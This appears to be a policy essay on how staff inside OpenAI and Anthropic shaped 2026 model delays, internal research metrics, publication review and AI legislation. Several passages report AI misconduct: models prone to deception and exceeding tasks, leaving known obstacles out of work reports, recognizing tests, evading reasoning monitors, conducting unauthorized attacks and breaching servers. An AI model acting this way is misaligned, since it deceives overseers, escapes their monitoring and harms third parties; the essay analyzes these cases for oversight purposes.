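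At the launch event, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to hold back larger models if monitorability fell "beyond a certain level", but he did not say what the level was. A governance researcher could improve this promise by adding a numerical threshold and a test for it. Without these, staff who think a model has become too hard to monitor cannot point to a rule the company is about to break.

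In an earlier case, the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush GPT-4o through its tests for catastrophic risk so that the company could keep to a launch date in May. The tests took about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. GPT-4o was far less capable than Astra, so hurrying was less dangerous, but the case is still an example of a company fitting its tests around a launch date. It happened only five months after OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

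### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's tests had a bigger effect on the next model. On September 28, news broke that the company had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

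The delay came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was holding its developer conference the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But keeping the release date would also have been risky, because OpenAI's agents had been involved in a series of security incidents and, as Jackson noted, investors seemed to be reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) connected the decision to a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up. A deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so even an executive who cared only about sales might have agreed to wait.

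OpenAI kept the same base model and planned to build later versions on it, so the cancellation cost less than abandoning the whole training effort would have. In late October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series. The cancellation also did not make OpenAI more cautious with the Astra model it had already released. The day after the news broke, OpenAI added information to that model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

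The next Astra model was GPT-6.2, and OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, between two and a half and seven weeks earlier.

It is hard to say how much safer the replacement was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the system card and found that it mainly compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests. GPT-6.1 had been more deceptive than earlier models, so OpenAI had probably fixed at least some of its problems. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is worryingly similar to the original problem. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

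To compensate, OpenAI tightened monitoring. It also adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, after finding that the models had become easier to trick. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released. But he thought that similar scores meant OpenAI was falling behind, because better models create harder problems and are better at recognizing tests. The release also makes Pachocki's promise look weaker, because monitorability had fallen again in some respects and OpenAI evidently did not think it had fallen far enough to hold the model back.

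### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic had made a similar decision in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. Selected organizations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations therefore had about two months to use this kind of model before the public got a version with safeguards.

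The value of those months depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them. If Epoch AI is right about exploitation, Anthropic could delay a general release without rivals immediately offering the same ability. The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, but a company in second place would find a delay harder to bear.

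The other delay came earlier, before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, which makes it different from OpenAI's pause in August.

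The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modeled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Delaying one training run would postpone those capabilities by the full six weeks only if all other progress stopped too. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the spare chips for other experiments. If this let the company make up 80% of the lost time, a purely illustrative figure, its own progress would slip by about eight days. The worldwide delay would be even shorter, because a rival that kept working might develop the dangerous capability first.

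The estimate therefore depends on how much progress relies on large pretraining runs and how far ahead Anthropic is, both of which are disputed. Someone who thought that Anthropic had a long lead and that little else could substitute for pretraining would expect a longer delay. A delay of two or three days is a good reason not to count the decision as a meaningful slowdown, but the estimate measures only time. Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, and if that work makes the next model harder to steal or better behaved, it helps even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date.

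### What would have happened anyway

Each of these delays had possible causes besides the advice of governance staff. The table lists the main ones, and who in each company had the formal power to refuse.

| Decision in 2026 | What waited | Who could say no | Other reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and the largest run until August 28 | Leadership | The attack on Hugging Face |
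| GPT-6 Astra | Release, by some weeks | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The same attack, and pressure from lawmakers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled; GPT-6.2 followed in November | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | More incidents, nervous investors and a flawed product |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release of a model of its class, by about two months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Blame if criminals used the model |
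| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining, by at least six weeks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Calls across the industry for a slowdown |

OpenAI's two-week pause would probably have happened even without governance staff. Its agents had just broken into another company's servers, so it had to secure its systems, and its security engineers would have insisted on it. Politicians were also watching. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a wave of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and growing support in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

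Governance staff probably made more difference to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework long before any of its models came near the Critical level, so when Astra's results arrived, the company already had a definition to compare them with and a list of protections to apply. Without the framework, executives would have had to decide from scratch, with a release approaching, whether Astra's impressive hacking scores called for anything unusual. The attack had made them more willing to be careful, but they could not have learned from it that Astra in particular needed encryption, isolation and monitoring in everyday use.

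The canceled launch of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence in favor of these jobs, even though OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel it. Staff had to design tests for deception and overreach, run them on a model weeks from release, and insist that the results were not good enough. An executive might have canceled the launch for business reasons after seeing the results, but without the staff's tests, OpenAI might have discovered the problem only through its customers.

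The Anthropic cases are harder to judge because Amodei announced the pretraining delay himself, and a chief executive who wants to slow down does not need staff to make him do it. Staff may have persuaded him, or the reverse. If Buck Shlegeris is right that one more worried employee adds little at Anthropic, the company might have done much the same without one of its governance teams.

No one outside the company could have refused in any of the five cases. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration about Astra's delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Jackson praised OpenAI for canceling GPT-6.1 but thought it reckless to rely on a private company to make such a decision, especially when competitors could take advantage of the gap.

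There is also no public record of OpenAI's advisers and executives disagreeing about any of these models. The executives had strong reasons of their own to be careful in 2026, so such a disagreement would be the real test of whether staff can stop a launch. OpenAI could make this much easier to judge by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, including any dissent, with each system card.

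## What governance research gains and loses inside a company

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that in October, when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down would want these numbers, but nobody outside the companies could have worked them out, because the evidence is in private code, usage logs and computing records. Governance researchers on the staff can study that evidence, but their employer decides what they may publish.

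### How much AI research AI does

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 long interviews and examined records of how staff used Claude Code, its programming tool. A persistent outsider might have been able to conduct the interviews. But people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and only the company could compare their answers with the records.

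The 26% estimate came a year later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how far Claude had led it.

This method could be biased in several ways. Suppose a researcher suggests an experiment in one sentence, and Claude designs it, runs it and writes it up. Raters might disagree about whether Claude or the researcher led the work, so a small change in the rating instructions could change the result a lot. A rating model might also score work by a similar model too highly. If a company switches to a new rating model halfway through the year, part of any rise may come from the switch. Anthropic could test for these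 problems by having people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

OpenAI's 46% cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26% because it is a success rate, not a share of all research. Agents could succeed at most of the tasks they receive while people still do most of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company calculated its earlier success rates. An AI classifier looked for evidence of whether an agent had done what a researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

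If the October figure relies on the same method, those omissions could matter. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 have uncertain outcomes, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As they learn what agents do well, the success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. It can also fall while the agents improve, if researchers start trusting them with harder work.

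Neither company's figure shows how much faster research is going. If agents did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly hold up the rest. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents produced. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

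A company's interests could bias its figures upward or downward, so readers can't correct for the bias by assuming that companies always exaggerate. High figures impress investors and recruits, and Anthropic published its estimate about two months before its stock market listing. But low figures help a company stay below its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

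The most useful result in OpenAI's September post shows how the company's own restrictions affected its use of computing power. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one dangerous model may therefore hardly slow the company down, because researchers find other uses for the chips. Outsiders could not have measured this, though they could have guessed it. OpenAI published the result even though it makes the August restrictions look like a smaller sacrifice than they first seemed.

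### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released another set of internal numbers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, and a lower score means better predictions.

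Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 before seeing them. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, a kind of average probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 here.

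OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. In perplexity, that is a fall from about 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

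Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. A limit on perplexity could work even for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, whereas an ordinary capability threshold requires someone to name the dangerous ability first.

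Outsiders quickly found an important change in the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, worked with Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, on the figures for 13 OpenAI models. They found that loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the new one. A government planning for more powerful AI would prepare very differently depending on which rate it expected.

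Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself. Loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this by setting the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability, on which higher is better:

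| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores much higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

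Kaplan also warned that companies could lower or raise a model's loss by changing how they train it or format the test. If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. This is a serious worry because a model that learns from rewards may learn to cheat to get them.

Ivanov's independent estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* supports the first of Kaplan's objections. Ivanov studied reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced private models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they would, especially once companies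 had a strong reason to look for improvements elsewhere. Even so, halving the speed would have a much larger effect than any pause in 2026.

There is also a mathematical reason not to rank models by perplexity alone. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity than a less accurate one that is more confident when it is right.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/16. The model that reads the word as one token has a perplexity of 16, while the model that splits it into two tokens, each with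 a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4.

Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same test text. But if they all had the text, one of them might train on it, on purpose or by accident. An outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan wants to combine measures of capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan has the better argument about the limit, but Pachocki's data revealed an acceleration that the public would otherwise have learned about later. The exchange also shows the value of inside access, since two rival companies published data they had kept private, and within days outsiders were finding new results and mistakes to avoid.

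### Publication review

Pachocki acknowledged that the perplexity figures would help OpenAI's competitors, and decided that shared safety standards were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that cost. A chief scientist is in a good position to make such a decision. Most governance researchers have to ask for permission, through a process that differs between companies but usually runs roughly like this:

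1. A manager decides whether the project is worth staff time.
2. The researcher asks for the data, and the people who control it may set conditions to protect users' privacy or the company's security.
3. The draft goes to reviewers. Security staff look for details that would help an attacker, lawyers look for legal risks, and research managers look for trade secrets. Communications and policy staff may consider how the paper would affect the company's reputation or a bill it cares about.
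4. The reviewers approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it.
5. The company chooses the form of release, such as a full paper with data or a short blog post without any.

Some limits on publication are necessary. A paper on biological weapons can contain instructions that nobody should publish, and users have a right to privacy. Even Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly over such limits, accepted some of them. But a reviewer who dislikes a finding can often cite a competitive or legal reason for holding it back, and readers never see the decision. Researchers also learn which projects reviewers reject and may stop proposing them.

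Selective release can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers complete 20 equally good studies of how its chatbot affects people at work. Ten find that it helps and ten that it harms. The company publishes nine of the favorable studies and three of the unfavorable ones. Readers see 12 papers, 75% of them favorable, although only 50% of the completed studies were. A government could not correct for this by checking each paper for errors or by averaging the published results.

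### The economists who left OpenAI

In 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had begun to hold back economic research with unwelcome results. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes the allegation that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, including Tom Cunningham, who later worked on METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss data.

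Cunningham left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a reply to staff, which WIRED also obtained, that a company that releases AI should build solutions to the problems it raises, not only point them out.

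WIRED relied largely on anonymous sources, and the disputed findings are unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were ready to release. But Kwon's reply defended a preference about what the company should publish, and a similar complaint followed within months. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders discusses a spring 2026 New York Times article about Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy and lobbying work. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five lines of research: AI's environmental effects, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women, differences between urban and rural users, its influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts.

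Lehane told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders noted that this remark did not deny the change in priorities, but accepted that it may be premature to forecast the long-run effects of such a new technology. One source described a stricter rule, under which OpenAI would not publish about a problem until it had a solution. Such a rule would be dangerous for catastrophic risks, because governments most need warning about the problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

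OpenAI has not followed that rule in its safety work. For example, it disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability before it had a solution. The reported problems mostly concern jobs, the environment and how people use ChatGPT. They show that policy staff can influence a research agenda, but are only indirect evidence about research on catastrophic risks. They matter more to an economist considering a job at OpenAI than to someone who would test its models for hacking ability.

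Anthropic has published some research that makes its product look bad. Saunders mentions one study of users who let Claude make personal decisions and later regretted it, and another in which junior engineers using Claude Code worked only slightly faster and understood their work less well. Saunders also thinks publishing bad news is part of Anthropic's brand. That would give the company a commercial reason to release some unflattering results, but perhaps not the ones that would hurt its business most.

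### Corporate and academic papers compared

Researchers can look for distortion across whole companies by comparing company publications with university ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. The researchers used keywords and an AI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects.

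The researchers found that companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Policy and governance remained a low priority, as did risks that appear once people use a product. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright. Companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from academia, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions involved.

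Strauss and colleagues argue that these gaps exist partly because companies have little commercial reason to publicize harm from their own products. But universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the same subjects, not much more than companies did. Companies also devoted a larger share of their output to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12%. Google DeepMind's output fell especially steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reports that it was publishing less for competitive reasons. Output also fell at several universities, though, so corporate secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

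The method has other limits. The AI model classified papers from their titles and abstracts and assigned each to a single subject, so it could easily miss a discussion of misinformation in a paper about testing. The researchers left out system cards, where companies report many of their safety findings, and probably undercounted Meta's papers. A peer-reviewed version, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), appeared in *IEEE Access*, but its data also end in March 2025, so it doesn't cover the measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026.

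Outsiders who compare published papers also cannot tell whether a company suppressed a line of research or nobody there wanted to do it. They would need a list of the projects that staff started. Medicine faced the same problem when drug companies left failed trials unpublished, and one remedy was to register trials before they began, so that people would notice missing results. An AI company could register its governance studies the same way and report each year how many papers its reviewers had delayed or refused, and why. Until companies do this, applicants for research jobs can at least ask for those numbers in an interview.

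## Whether company advocacy leads to better AI law

Legislators who write AI laws need facts that only the companies have, and often get them from the companies' policy staff. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know they don't understand a technology look for people who do, and that the dominant companies supplying the expertise have their own interests. An employee who tells a legislator's aide that a safety test is unreliable may prevent a bad law or talk the aide out of a good one, and the aide may not be able to tell which.

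Companies also draft legal text, publicly support or oppose bills, and pay for political campaigns. Drafted text saves a small legislative office a lot of work, and an endorsement can reassure a governor who is afraid of driving an industry away. Anthropic has funded opponents of the political action committee Leading the Future, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI dropped plans to give that committee another $25 million.

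Federal law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Both sums are small compared with the cost of training a model. They exclude state lobbying, though the most important AI bill of 2024 was a state bill. The filings don't have to show which side a company took or what wording it wanted, so tracing its influence requires looking at the bills.

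### How one California bill changed

Researchers can measure the influence of advocacy by comparing a draft with the requests people made about it, and then with the next draft. Yackee and Yackee did this for 30 federal agency rules and nearly 1,700 public comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Bills are harder to study this way because legislators do much of their bargaining in private. California's SB 1047 is an unusually good case because Anthropic put its requests in writing.

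State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. An early version included a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of another committee, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators changed the bill in August.

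| Subject | Earlier draft | Anthropic's position | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A Frontier Model Division under a Board of Frontier Models | Detailed guidance from the division would be too rigid for such a young field | No division, but the state's Government Operations Agency got some of its powers |
| Enforcement before any harm | The attorney general could sue over poor safety practices | The state should concentrate on deterring harm | Much narrower powers to act before harm |
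| Companies' safety protocols | Required | Their quality should affect a company's liability | Courts would consider them when assessing liability |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | The agency should not set binding rules for auditors | Audits stayed, and the agency could set binding rules |

Anthropic clearly influenced the bill. Its letter came before the amendments, several of which matched its requests, and Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the company's core concerns. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reported that the state would have less power to hold AI companies to account under the amended bill. But Anthropic still had concerns, including the agency's power over auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

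Others were also pressing for changes. Wiener had already amended the bill for developers who publish their models' weights. An August 19 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still described "substantial problems" with the bill. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. An amendment that matches Anthropic's request is therefore not proof that Anthropic alone caused the change, though the whole set of amendments is hard to explain without Anthropic.

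In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks. Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (techyes, *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*). The state Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). In September, Newsom vetoed the bill, which Anthropic had helped weaken.

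### Amodei's defense of compromise

Amodei gave Anthropic's side of this history in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) printed in Chinese translation. He was answering a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong laws. In 2024, he wrote, the company concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, was too small to count. For several weeks Amodei spent hours a day on the bill. He sketched alternative designs, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the companies still found the amended bill too strict. He also called the governor to repeat Anthropic's support.

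Amodei believes the original bill never had a chance. He also blames AI safety advocates for pushing a bill that was too strong and making the argument too partisan, which he thinks unintentionally helped build the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026. The weaker bill was vetoed, so Anthropic's amendments were not enough, but that doesn't show Amodei was right. Nobody can know whether a harder campaign for the original would have done worse.

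Amodei's account of SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, is better evidence for compromise. Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill. The bill's authors then weakened the text until at least one other large company could accept it. Amodei says this first law made it possible to work for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

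If Amodei is right about the politics, one company's policy staff can push for a stronger law and still need a competitor's consent to get it passed. That is a reason to want people who care about preventing catastrophe in policy jobs at the companies that usually object. It also worries critics of corporate influence, because a legislator who needs a large company's consent has to let that company help decide what the law requires.

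80,000 Hours counts effective lobbying among the ways a responsible company could do a lot of good, and thinks it works better when the company is at the cutting edge of AI. This fits Amodei's account that Anthropic's support counted for less when the company was small. But if some of the influence comes from building more powerful models, a policy employee can't assume it has no downside.

### State bills in 2026

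OpenAI became friendlier to state regulation in 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, "at the 11th hour", a bill on independent auditing in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring about the change. The company's spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

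Endorsing a bill late can still help, because a governor may be more willing to sign a bill that a leading company supports. But it is weaker evidence of good intentions than early support, because late in the process legislators have settled most of the text and a company that expects to lose gains little by continuing to object. Curi's sources also said that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and focus on making the rules as favorable to themselves as they can. In Washington, some policymakers complained that AI companies opposed proposals at one point and supported them at another.

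AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by making large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big technology companies over the proposal. Anthropic would have to pay for these assessments too, so its position is better evidence than support for a rule it already follows.

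The proposal may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the state Senate put it into an economic development bill in July, while the House version has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December, and the bill dies if they don't finish by January 5. One company's support can do little if the negotiators can't agree on the rest of the bill.

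### The federal draft that leaked

OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal AI regulation eight days apart in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's plan would not let an outside evaluator block a model, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, which is closer to aviation regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

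Anthropic's staff then turned the proposal into legal text and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes how it would have worked. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found a listed type of imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

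The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluator's.

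Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress, and thought it much weaker. Anthropic's draft had no standards or licenses for evaluators, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Both bills would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the Commerce Department could not have tightened the standards in Anthropic's version, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress. Hashim did praise parts of the draft, including its better provisions on security, on models that escape containment, and on automated AI research.

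Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how leaving the model in use might harm people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported within days that the company would revise the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He also said the text translated the June proposal and did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. A weak draft from the company with the best reputation for safety can also become the starting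 point for negotiations, from which other companies will bargain down.

Amodei accepted responsibility. He said in December that the company should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill, that its provisions on state laws were too broad, and that he had not read it because Anthropic was not seriously trying to pass it. He still said that the company always advocates exactly what it publishes. Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contradicts that claim on at least one point. It called for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators, but the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set any.

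Amodei's argument about courts is better. He thinks officials who can block any model they like often don't have to follow a rigorous process and may end up approving more than they should, while officials who must justify themselves to a court tend to be stricter. That is a good reason to make officials explain their decisions, but not a reason for the court to consider only the harm of blocking a model, or for the department to have to wait until the danger is imminent.

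The episode also shows how much the people who draft such texts can matter. Amodei had spent weeks on SB 1047, but in 2026 he left the drafting of a federal bill to his staff, and their text was weaker than his public position. A more careful employee might have noticed that standards were missing before any congressional office saw the draft.

### The November plan

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a stronger plan. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes the five principles:

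1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, through a defined administrative process.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
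4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people.
5. Legislation would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

The power to block training is the biggest change from the October draft, which concerned a model's release or use. It would let the government act before a dangerous model existed. The standard for blocking is also easier to meet. It was an imminent danger above a fixed size in October and an "unacceptable risk to the public" in November. Amodei said in December that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, which reverses the draft's most criticized feature.

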